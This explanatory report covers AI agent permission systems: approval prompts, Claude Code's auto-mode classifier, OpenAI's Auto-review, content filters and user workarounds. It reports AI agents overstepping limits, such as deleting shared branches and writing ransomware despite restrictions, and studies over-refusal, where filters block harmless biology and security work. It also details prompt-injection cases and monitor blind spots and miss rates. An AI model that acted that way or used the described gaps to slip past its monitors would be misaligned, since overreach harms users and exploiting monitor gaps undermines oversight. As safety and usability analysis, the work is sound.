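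*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) instead tries to reduce false alerts by writing more specific detection rules. A rule for database attacks could require more than the words "drop table", but if it is too specific, attackers can avoid it by changing a detail. Teams also add exclusions to existing rules, such as one that ignores the furniture seller's sales page. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exclusions accumulate and persist. If the shop stops selling the table but the exclusion stays, an attacker could use that page without triggering an alert.

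## Approval prompts and the classifiers replacing them

An approval prompt is an alert that holds up an AI agent until a person answers it. Coding agents raise many of them because they work largely through shell commands, which can do anything from running a test to wiping a database. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read a project's files without asking, but in Manual mode it asks the user to approve most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced a less intrusive alternative in March 2026, described this rule as "purposefully conservative". The rule treats running a test and deleting a folder alike, just as the conservative merge treats used and unused inputs alike.

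Anthropic and OpenAI now offer language models that answer most of these approval requests in the user's place. Whether this makes agents safer depends partly on how carefully users were answering them before.

### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of plans when Claude Code presented a plan for a whole task. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many people approve individual commands by reflex.

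A high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the prompts, because most commands are harmless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requested commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99%, and someone who never read the prompts would approve 100%. Real users approve a smaller share than either, presumably because they also reject harmless commands they consider pointless or wrong. The rate doesn't show whether the dangerous commands are among those they reject.

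The figure for plans has a similar problem. People may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library or leaves out a feature, and a plan contains far more to object to than a single command. The 39% does show that users read plans and are willing to reject them. The rise from 93% to 97% is harder to interpret, because the two figures may cover different users and mixes of commands, and an agent that made fewer mistakes would also get more approvals.

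### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

A better test is to show people a dangerous command and see whether they stop it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation was about. The dangerous command never ran, even if a tester approved it.

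Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow an action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier alone. The testers did even worse on the commands that the classifier missed, refusing 6 of 116 (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%).

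The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% of those after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation would explain the decline, but so would reasonable distrust of the prompts, since the earlier ones had given the testers little cause for alarm. Some of the drop might also reflect differences between testers, because unless the software placed the dangerous prompt at random, those who clicked quickly may have been more likely to see it late.

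The 13.6% may not hold for developers in general. The testers had no project of their own at stake, while someone working on a company's live database has much more to lose from a careless click. But knowing that they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The experiment measured only one kind of error, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Still, these problems seem unlikely to account for a gap of 75 percentage points.

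Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded each session for harm and for how clearly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users were doing their own work, which is an advantage over the experiment, but they also chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the task. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's percentage would be lower without any gain in safety.

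### Prompts that explain the consequence

People may also approve dangerous actions because the prompt leaves out what they need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a careful person who saw only this request might well approve it.

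The proposed alternative, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, records which files the agent made from which data. It applies the conservative merge, so each new file inherits the history of all its inputs. Before the agent sends the attachment, the screen shows the user's original restriction, the exact action and a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The user can open the records behind that statement.

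Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the restriction and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
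| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequence seemed to help further, but with only 20 people per group the result is uncertain. After adjustment for differences in the tasks, the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the full history, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps, both with the ledger and with the full history.

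Even with the barest prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. They knew that their job was to review requests, and they had only 12 to review, half of them unsafe on average. Someone who sees one dangerous command in a hundred would have less reason to read closely. Better prompts also take longer to answer. At the median times, 50 decisions would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 28 minutes with the ledger, so an agent that asks constantly would soon exhaust the user's patience.

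Hossain and colleagues also let the software behind the ledger block actions itself, without asking anyone. In tests with two small language models, this cut the number of attacks that succeeded from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. The number of harmless tasks that each model completed fell by 4 out of 120. These results depend on complete records. When some of the records were missing and the software blocked whatever it could not assess, the models finished only 77% of harmless tasks. (A person can also endorse a piece of data once, instead of approving each action that uses it.)

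### Predicting what the user would say

Software could instead learn which requests a particular person tends to allow. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, a 2026 paper from Umar Iqbal's research group, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide whether it could share items such as their calendar or passport details with various tools. The researchers then built a model that predicted each person's decisions from their earlier answers and those of similar people.

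The model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, whereas allowing every request would have been right about 69% of the time. With no earlier decisions to learn from, its accuracy was 66.9%, slightly below that baseline. Using only its high-confidence predictions raised accuracy to 94.4% but left about three-quarters of requests to the user. The test excluded cases in which participants wanted the assistant to ask again next time, and those may be the hardest to predict.

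A model that correctly predicts what users will allow can still make bad decisions, because it will overshare when they do. Participants often shared more than a task required. Even when they had correctly judged a piece of data to be unnecessary, they allowed the assistant to share it about 38% of the time. Predicting the user's answer makes the most sense for questions of personal preference, such as who may see a list of favourite films. It makes less sense for deciding whether a command will destroy a database, because the user's usual answer may be a reflex.

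### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's auto mode evaluates both the action and whether the user asked for it. It mainly targets honest mistakes and overeager behaviour, in which an agent goes further than the user wanted while trying to help. For example, one of Anthropic's agents misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a shared repository.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code takes the first of these steps that settles the matter:

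1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. It allows actions that only read data, along with edits to files in the project folder, which the user can inspect later through version control. Some protected files are exceptions.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and requests to outside services.
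4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the denial and can try another way.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block if in doubt, gives a one-word answer. If the filter allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model reviews the same material, reasoning step by step before it decides.

Suppose a user types "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete a group of branches from the shared server. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer and the deletion would be hard to undo. The agent is instructed to look for a safer path and not to get around the block, so it could list the branches and ask which ones to delete. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

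The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and text on a hostile web page can't reach it directly. A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. In Anthropic's tests, a version that also received the explanations and results was worse at catching overeager actions. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

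Withholding tool results from the classifier also causes some false positives. For example, an agent may look up a temporary folder's name, store it in a variable and then try to delete the folder using that variable. The classifier never receives the lookup result, so it can't identify the folder and blocks the command. The agent can usually fix this by writing out the folder's full name and trying again.

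### False blocks and missed actions

Anthropic's tests from March used 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

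The reasoning check examines only what the filter has flagged. It can release harmless actions, but it can't catch anything the filter let through, so adding it can't reduce the number of misses and may increase it. Anthropic accepted some more misses in return for a much lower false-positive rate.

Out of 500 harmless actions that reach the classifier, the filter alone would wrongly block about 42, while both stages together would wrongly block an average of 2 (500 × 0.004). If the errors were independent, about 87% of sessions of this length would still have at least one false block. Because the agent can try again, a false block usually adds one extra step. False blocks would be a serious nuisance if each one stopped the work until a person stepped in.

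Most of the classifier's blocks may still be wrong, because dangerous actions are rare. If 1 in 1,000 reviewed actions were dangerous, then among 10,000 actions the classifier would correctly block about 8 and wrongly block about 40. In auto mode these blocks go to the agent first, and the user has to decide only if they continue.

A low false-positive rate can still produce many blocked sessions. At a rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with only 26 reviewed actions would include a false block. About 10% of auto mode sessions at the software company Gusto included at least one block, which Anthropic cited as evidence that the classifier was "doing real work". False blocks alone could produce that share if sessions were about that long, so someone would have to check what the classifier blocked to know whether it was preventing harm.

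The 17% figure is based on about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) does not give the agent permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Better detection of dangerous commands would not solve this, because the classifier also has to determine what the user meant to authorise. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

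Anthropic said in March that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had switched off all approval prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checked every action. The experiment with paid testers suggests that few people stay that careful throughout a long session. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and told Anthropic about some of the ones that worked. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared attacks and a second set that Apollo had kept secret. On the secret set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those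 that the old one had caught.

The 17%, 7% and 11% miss rates are not comparable because they cover different kinds of actions. The 17% comes from real agents that were trying to help, the 7% from attacks that Apollo designed to expose the classifier's weaknesses, and the 11% from commands in the tester experiment that were meant to be obviously dangerous. The classifier also changed between March, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and September, by which time it used Claude Sonnet 5 and had a much longer list of actions to block.

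### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit the project and run local commands. It needs approval only for actions outside those limits, such as using the network. Auto-review sends approval requests to a second agent without changing the limits.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative in 4 of those 7 cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3. With manual approval, it would have stopped 720 times. The sandbox therefore kept most actions from needing a decision. The product's documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, advises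 users who get too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox before they loosen the reviewer's policy.

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the reviewer receives tool results as well as the user's messages. It can also look up missing facts. If an agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never gave, the reviewer can check where the number came from, which Anthropic's classifier cannot do. The drawback is that hostile text in a tool result also reaches the reviewer.

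In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. This is good evidence that it seldom blocks actions users would allow, but weaker evidence that the approvals were safe, because some users may not have read what they were approving. Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour and 99.3% of artificial prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. When the injections also included attempts at destructive deletion and data tampering, it denied 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses too minor to need blocking.

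In an article about its automated code reviewer, OpenAI explained that it had deliberately accepted slightly more missed problems in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass tools that are slow or noisy.

After a denial, Codex must find a safer alternative or ask the user, and it is not allowed to pursue the same result by another route. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can override a denial, but the override covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse it.

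### What a statistical check can promise

In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for people on its individual and team plans. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) reported in late September that auto mode had become the default with version 2.1.283. According to Anthropic's latest documentation, from that version on, new sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan unless a setting specifies another mode. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps.

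These products make agents much easier to use, but their checks are statistical. The conservative merge misses none of the flows it models, but a classifier has no such guarantee, and its measured error rates may not hold for new kinds of task or attack. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Red-teamers have misled it into approving commands, and it never examines what an agent does inside the sandbox.

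Auto mode's most impressive result comes from a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% without it. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the comparison may be out of date.

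This test is weak evidence of how much Anthropic's classifier contributes. With all permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models were resisting almost all of them without the classifier. The true success rate with the classifier could also be higher than the zero observed. If the 720 attempts were independent, it could be as high as about 0.4%. Ten attempts at the same attack are not independent, however, and counting only the 72 different attacks raises that limit to about 4%. A real attacker could also keep changing an attack until it worked.

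Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve one action after another. But he pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands it had missed, and wanted more independent evidence on prompt injection. He described a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files with a particular tool before running the tests. The tool steals the user's data, but the command to run it looks like routine preparation, so Willison could not see how any version of auto mode would stop it. Later that month, the security blog Embrace The Red demonstrated an attack on auto mode that ran code on the user's computer after the user had asked for a summary of a website, according to Convective's *Is Claude Code Auto Mode Safe?*.

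If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", meaning not to upload changes to the shared repository, the classifier treats this as a reason to block uploads. But the instruction may disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Users who need a firm limit can set a deny rule against the push command, which stays in force in every mode, though deny rules cover only the commands users think to list. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm, because the best models have proved so good at getting through firewalls when their instructions appear to come from a credible source.

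## Refusals and content filters that catch harmless requests

Chat and coding services screen users' requests to keep their models from helping with threats such as malware and biological weapons. Researchers call it over-refusal when this screening blocks a harmless request. Biologists and security engineers are especially likely to encounter it because their ordinary work resembles the misuse that the filters are meant to catch.

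### Screening and thresholds

Developers train the model to decline some requests, and it writes those refusals itself. Anthropic and OpenAI also run classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. Each scores how harmful the text seems, and the service blocks anything that scores above a threshold. The user then gets an error message or an answer from a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

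Suppose a classifier gives these invented scores to seven requests, three of them harmful:

| Request | Score | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write ransomware (harmful) | 0.95 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Break into a company's server (harmful) | 0.80 | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| Analyse malware found on our server | 0.70 | allowed | blocked | blocked |
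| Scan our own network for weaknesses | 0.55 | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| Scan a stranger's network for weaknesses (harmful) | 0.50 | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| Fix a login bug | 0.20 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Explain what a firewall does | 0.05 | allowed | allowed | allowed |

At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier misses two harmful requests and blocks nothing harmless. At 0.6 it misses one harmful request and blocks one harmless one, and at 0.4 it catches all three harmful requests but also blocks two of the four harmless ones. No threshold gets all seven right, because the malware analysis scores higher than the scan of a stranger's network. A better classifier might fix that, but it would still have trouble telling the two scans apart, since it usually cannot check who owns the network.

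Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and gives two reasons for it: fewer harmful requests get through, and someone who finds a small gap in the filter is likely to reach one of the harmless requests in the margin.

Researchers often choose a refusal rate first, then set the threshold to match. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well each resisted attacks. Without a common refusal rate, a classifier could look safer just because it refused more.

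### Flags that outlast a message

A false positive does little harm if it affects one message and the user can carry on. But in April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude could reject even a simple follow-up if it had flagged something earlier in the conversation, so security researchers had to restart the whole session. Much like an agent's context label, the flag could affect later messages as well as the one that triggered it.

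Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of messages, independently of each other, in conversations of 50 messages. If each flag blocks only its own message, the user loses an average of 0.25 messages per conversation. If the first flag also blocks everything after it, the average loss is about 6 messages, and 22% of conversations end early. The filter may still need to read earlier messages, because nobody can judge a message like "now do the same for the other server" without knowing what came before it.

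Flags can also apply to a whole account. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent sent flagged requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cybersecurity skills. Repeated flags could send all of a user's requests there, including those unrelated to security. OpenAI also tells developers that it may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews their activity. Unlike a label under the conservative merge, an account flag can be removed after a review or when the restriction expires.

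### Over-refusal in 2026 models

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models in August. Two other language models judged each reply, and Jordan counted it as a refusal only when both judged it to be one. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the models refused in three harmless sets and one harmful set. Claude Opus 5 has an extra column for prompts that Anthropic's classifier blocked.

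| Test set | Opus 5: classifier | Opus 5: model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (harmless) | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | 17.4 | 6.2 | 9.9 | 19.3 | 32.8 |
| FalseReject (harmless) | 13.0 | 15.7 | 26.3 | 27.1 | 45.2 |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 34.6 | 59.7 | 71.2 | 91.6 | 98.4 |

XSTest is older, and these models have nearly solved it. The other two harmless sets consist of prompts chosen to look dangerous, so a score of 45% does not mean Haiku refuses almost half of what people normally ask. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since August.

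Opus 5 and its classifier together stopped 94% of the HarmBench prompts, slightly fewer than Haiku's 98%, but they stopped only 29% of FalseReject, compared with 45% for Haiku. Across all ten sets, the classifier blocked 794 prompts and Opus 5 itself refused 790. Retraining the model to refuse less would therefore leave about half of the refusals in place. (GPT-5.6 Sol's provider blocked another 146 prompts, which the table leaves out.)

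A refusal rate is a poor measure of safety on its own. Youden's J counts both kinds of refusal:

J = share of hazardous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

J is the share of harmful inputs a model refuses minus the share of harmless inputs it refuses, so a model that refuses everything scores 0, the same as one that refuses nothing. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models refused toxin sequences and harmless biological sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences, for a J of 0.45. Opus 4.8 refused slightly fewer toxins (76.4%) but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences, for a J of 0.70. Haiku 4.5 refused no sequences of either kind, for a J of 0.

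In May, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found even larger differences. It tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design, arranged in groups of three that differed only in the target. One group asked for a protein that binds to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier versions', and it was no better at detecting the riskiest prompts. Even J depends on classifying the riskiest prompts as hazardous, and a protein that binds to a toxin might be part of a treatment. Weidener and colleagues add that a refusal does more damage in an automated pipeline than in a chat because it ends the whole run.

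In cybersecurity, models seem to give too much weight to the wording of a request. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tested three models on 2,390 requests from an authorised competition in which teams defend computer systems. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall. They refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a request by what it would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how technically complex it is, how useful it is to defenders and how often legitimate users need it. The last two are reasons to allow a request, and a filter that scores only danger ignores them.

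### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and block. The version that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026 screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe, which is a detector that needs little compute, checks every exchange using numbers the main model has already computed while writing. It passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. As with the two-stage review of agent actions, the first stage can flag exchanges readily because a flag alone doesn't block them.

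Anthropic ran this system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of it, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the share wrongly flagged should be lower. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to computing costs.

The first generation, from January 2025, cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. The new system refused 0.05% of queries, about a third less than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older system on production traffic. This is a fairer comparison than Anthropic's reported 87% drop, which is measured from the earlier 0.38%. The savings in computing are much clearer, since the new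 system's overhead was 3.5% of the old one's. Testers found one serious weakness in the new system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one, though a single case is too few for a precise rate.

Specialists can face much higher refusal rates than these averages. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported false positives on 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but on 26% of those in GPQA, which has expert-level questions. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a professional chemist and the filter blocks 26% of those requests. That would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, but the chemists would find the service barely usable. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem is that small classifiers are not good enough at telling harmless chemistry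 questions from harmful ones.

### Professionals blocked or moved to weaker models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with its largest safety margin yet. Its filters blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a weaker Claude model. According to a June 2026 news report, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Another user filed a bug report because Fable 5 would not help edit a security architect's résumé.

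Tech Jack Solutions reported an early Anthropic figure showing that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%.

Anthropic had also hidden some safeguards that limited help with building rival frontier models. After researchers objected, it made them visible, apologised and told Fortune (2026) that "we made the wrong tradeoff". It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. At the end of June, after Amazon researchers reported a way past the cybersecurity filter, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms in routine coding and debugging.

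Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the original decision to release the model without waiting for a more precise filter. It argues that waiting would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. It also argues that helpful and harmful biology can look alike, since making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that a mistake could be catastrophic. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

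Many of those remaining blocks result from policy. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems, is high-risk dual use. Fable 5's filter is supposed to block it until Anthropic has better ways to tell who is asking, so a more accurate classifier would not help the tester.

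Other blocks look like plain errors. In May, AppSec Santa (2026) reported getting a policy violation notice after asking Claude Code about a worm that steals credentials from Claude Code users. Anthropic later classified reverse-engineering malware as a benign use for Fable 5.

### Access for verified professionals

The notice pointed AppSec Santa's writer to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the filters for people who prove who they are and describe their work. It has three tiers: Defense Access, for work such as malware analysis and incident response; Red Team Access, for authorised attacks on a client's systems; and Specialized Access. Independent researchers can apply only for Defense Access. A similar programme for the life sciences relaxes the biology filters.

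OpenAI has acknowledged that its filters may affect legitimate security work while it calibrates them. It runs a program called Trusted Access for Cyber, with levels called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Each Blue approval covers a particular person or service, a particular model and a particular product. With the newer GPT-6.2 models, Blue users get the standard safeguards, and OpenAI reduces refusals only for Red users.

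Verification establishes who sent a request, which the text alone cannot show, but it doesn't remove the classifier's errors. In an email that Fintable (2026) posted in September, Anthropic told a customer that approved users might still hit false positives and could report them. The exemption may also be too broad, as it can be for trusted processes in multilevel security. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, got approval within days on the condition that ransomware would stay off limits, then found that Claude Code wrote it anyway.

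### Switching to other models

A blocked user may switch to a weaker model, since even a worse answer can be better than none. They might choose an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, outside the original developer's filters and monitoring. If legitimate users leave, the filter that blocked them covers less of the work people do with AI, and its developer hears less about its false positives.

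Users whom a proprietary model refuses can turn to open-weight models, which are only months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, checked when a publicly available proprietary model had first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a general capability index. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi scored higher than Fable 5, so a biologist whom Fable 5 refused in June could download a model with a better overall score by November. However, the index doesn't measure biology separately, and the gap in cybersecurity is wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, matches what the leading closed models could do six or seven months earlier.

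No published study appears to have measured how many people switch models because of refusals. Complaints show that users are frustrated, but some frustrated users stay, and others leave because of price or speed. The notice that Helton kept getting suggested switching, but to an older Claude model. Anthropic's August update would make a good test, because it removed most biology fallbacks on a known date. If over-blocking had driven biologists away, their use of Fable 5 should have risen more after the update than use in fields where the filters stayed the same.

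## What people do when a control gets in the way

Switching to another AI model after a refusal is a workaround. People have long worked around passwords, permission prompts and hospital scanners, usually to finish legitimate work. The table sorts workarounds by their effect on the control.

| What people do | Example | Effect on the control |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without reading | Click "yes" on every prompt | It flags the action, but nobody considers the flag |
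| Write a standing exception | Allow every Python command | It stops checking one kind of action |
| Switch it off | Start an agent with all checks bypassed | It stops checking anything |
| Move the work elsewhere | Discuss work on a private messaging app | It still runs but no longer covers the work |
| Mislabel data at the source | Scan a copy of a patient's wristband | It checks false information |

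### Approving without reading

Windows Vista introduced User Account Control, which asked people to approve changes to the whole computer, such as installing a program or turning off the firewall. Fathi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of the core of Windows, reported in the post *User Account Control* that half of all sessions in the first months included at least one prompt. Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts, rising to 91% after Vista's first major update. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt, and some did not remember seeing one.

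As with coding agents, the high approval rate alone proves little. The 13% is better evidence of a problem, since people who don't know why a prompt has appeared can't judge it well. But some of them may have read the prompt and not understood it, and Fathi admitted that the wording was hard to decipher.

Many of the prompts were also unnecessary. Windows itself caused about 40% of them, and many other programs requested administrator rights they didn't need. As developers fixed their software, the number of programs and tasks that triggered prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149, and the share of sessions with a prompt fell from 50% to 33%. People did not become more likely to refuse the prompts that remained. They may already have formed a habit of approving them, or the remaining requests may have been just as harmless.

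Microsoft then tested clearer prompts for Windows 7, and 83% of participants could explain why the prompts appeared. Understanding improved a lot, but Fathi does not report whether people refused more of the harmful requests. Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control* describes a later default that dropped the prompt for some routine tasks, such as pairing a Bluetooth device or installing an update from Windows Update.

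### Standing exceptions

Users of a coding agent can answer a whole class of prompts in advance by writing an allow-rule. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program written for an interpreter such as Python or Node.

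Rules that allow every command for an interpreter are much broader than they look. Suppose an agent keeps asking to run "python test.py", and the user allows every command that starts with "python". The tests now run without interruption, but so would a one-line Python program that deletes the user's files or uploads their passwords.

Anthropic does not say whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule let the agent run almost anything. If they are shares of the rule-writers, about 24% of active users did.

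Users could reasonably avoid repetitive prompts with a rule that allows only the project's test command. But the agent may word the command slightly differently next time and trigger another prompt, which gives users a reason to write a broader rule, such as one that allows any code run through an interpreter. That rule exempts programs the agent has not yet written, so nobody can have evaluated them. Multilevel security systems also made standing exceptions for trusted processes, but someone was supposed to evaluate those programs first.

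### Switching the control off

Claude Code also has a mode that bypasses permission checks. 25% of interactive sessions started in this mode, and 62% of users had either used it or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 25% is a better guide to how often the checks were off, because the 62% includes people who only silenced a single harmless command. Some of the sessions that bypassed the checks may have run in disposable environments where an agent could do little damage. But Anthropic says that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks.

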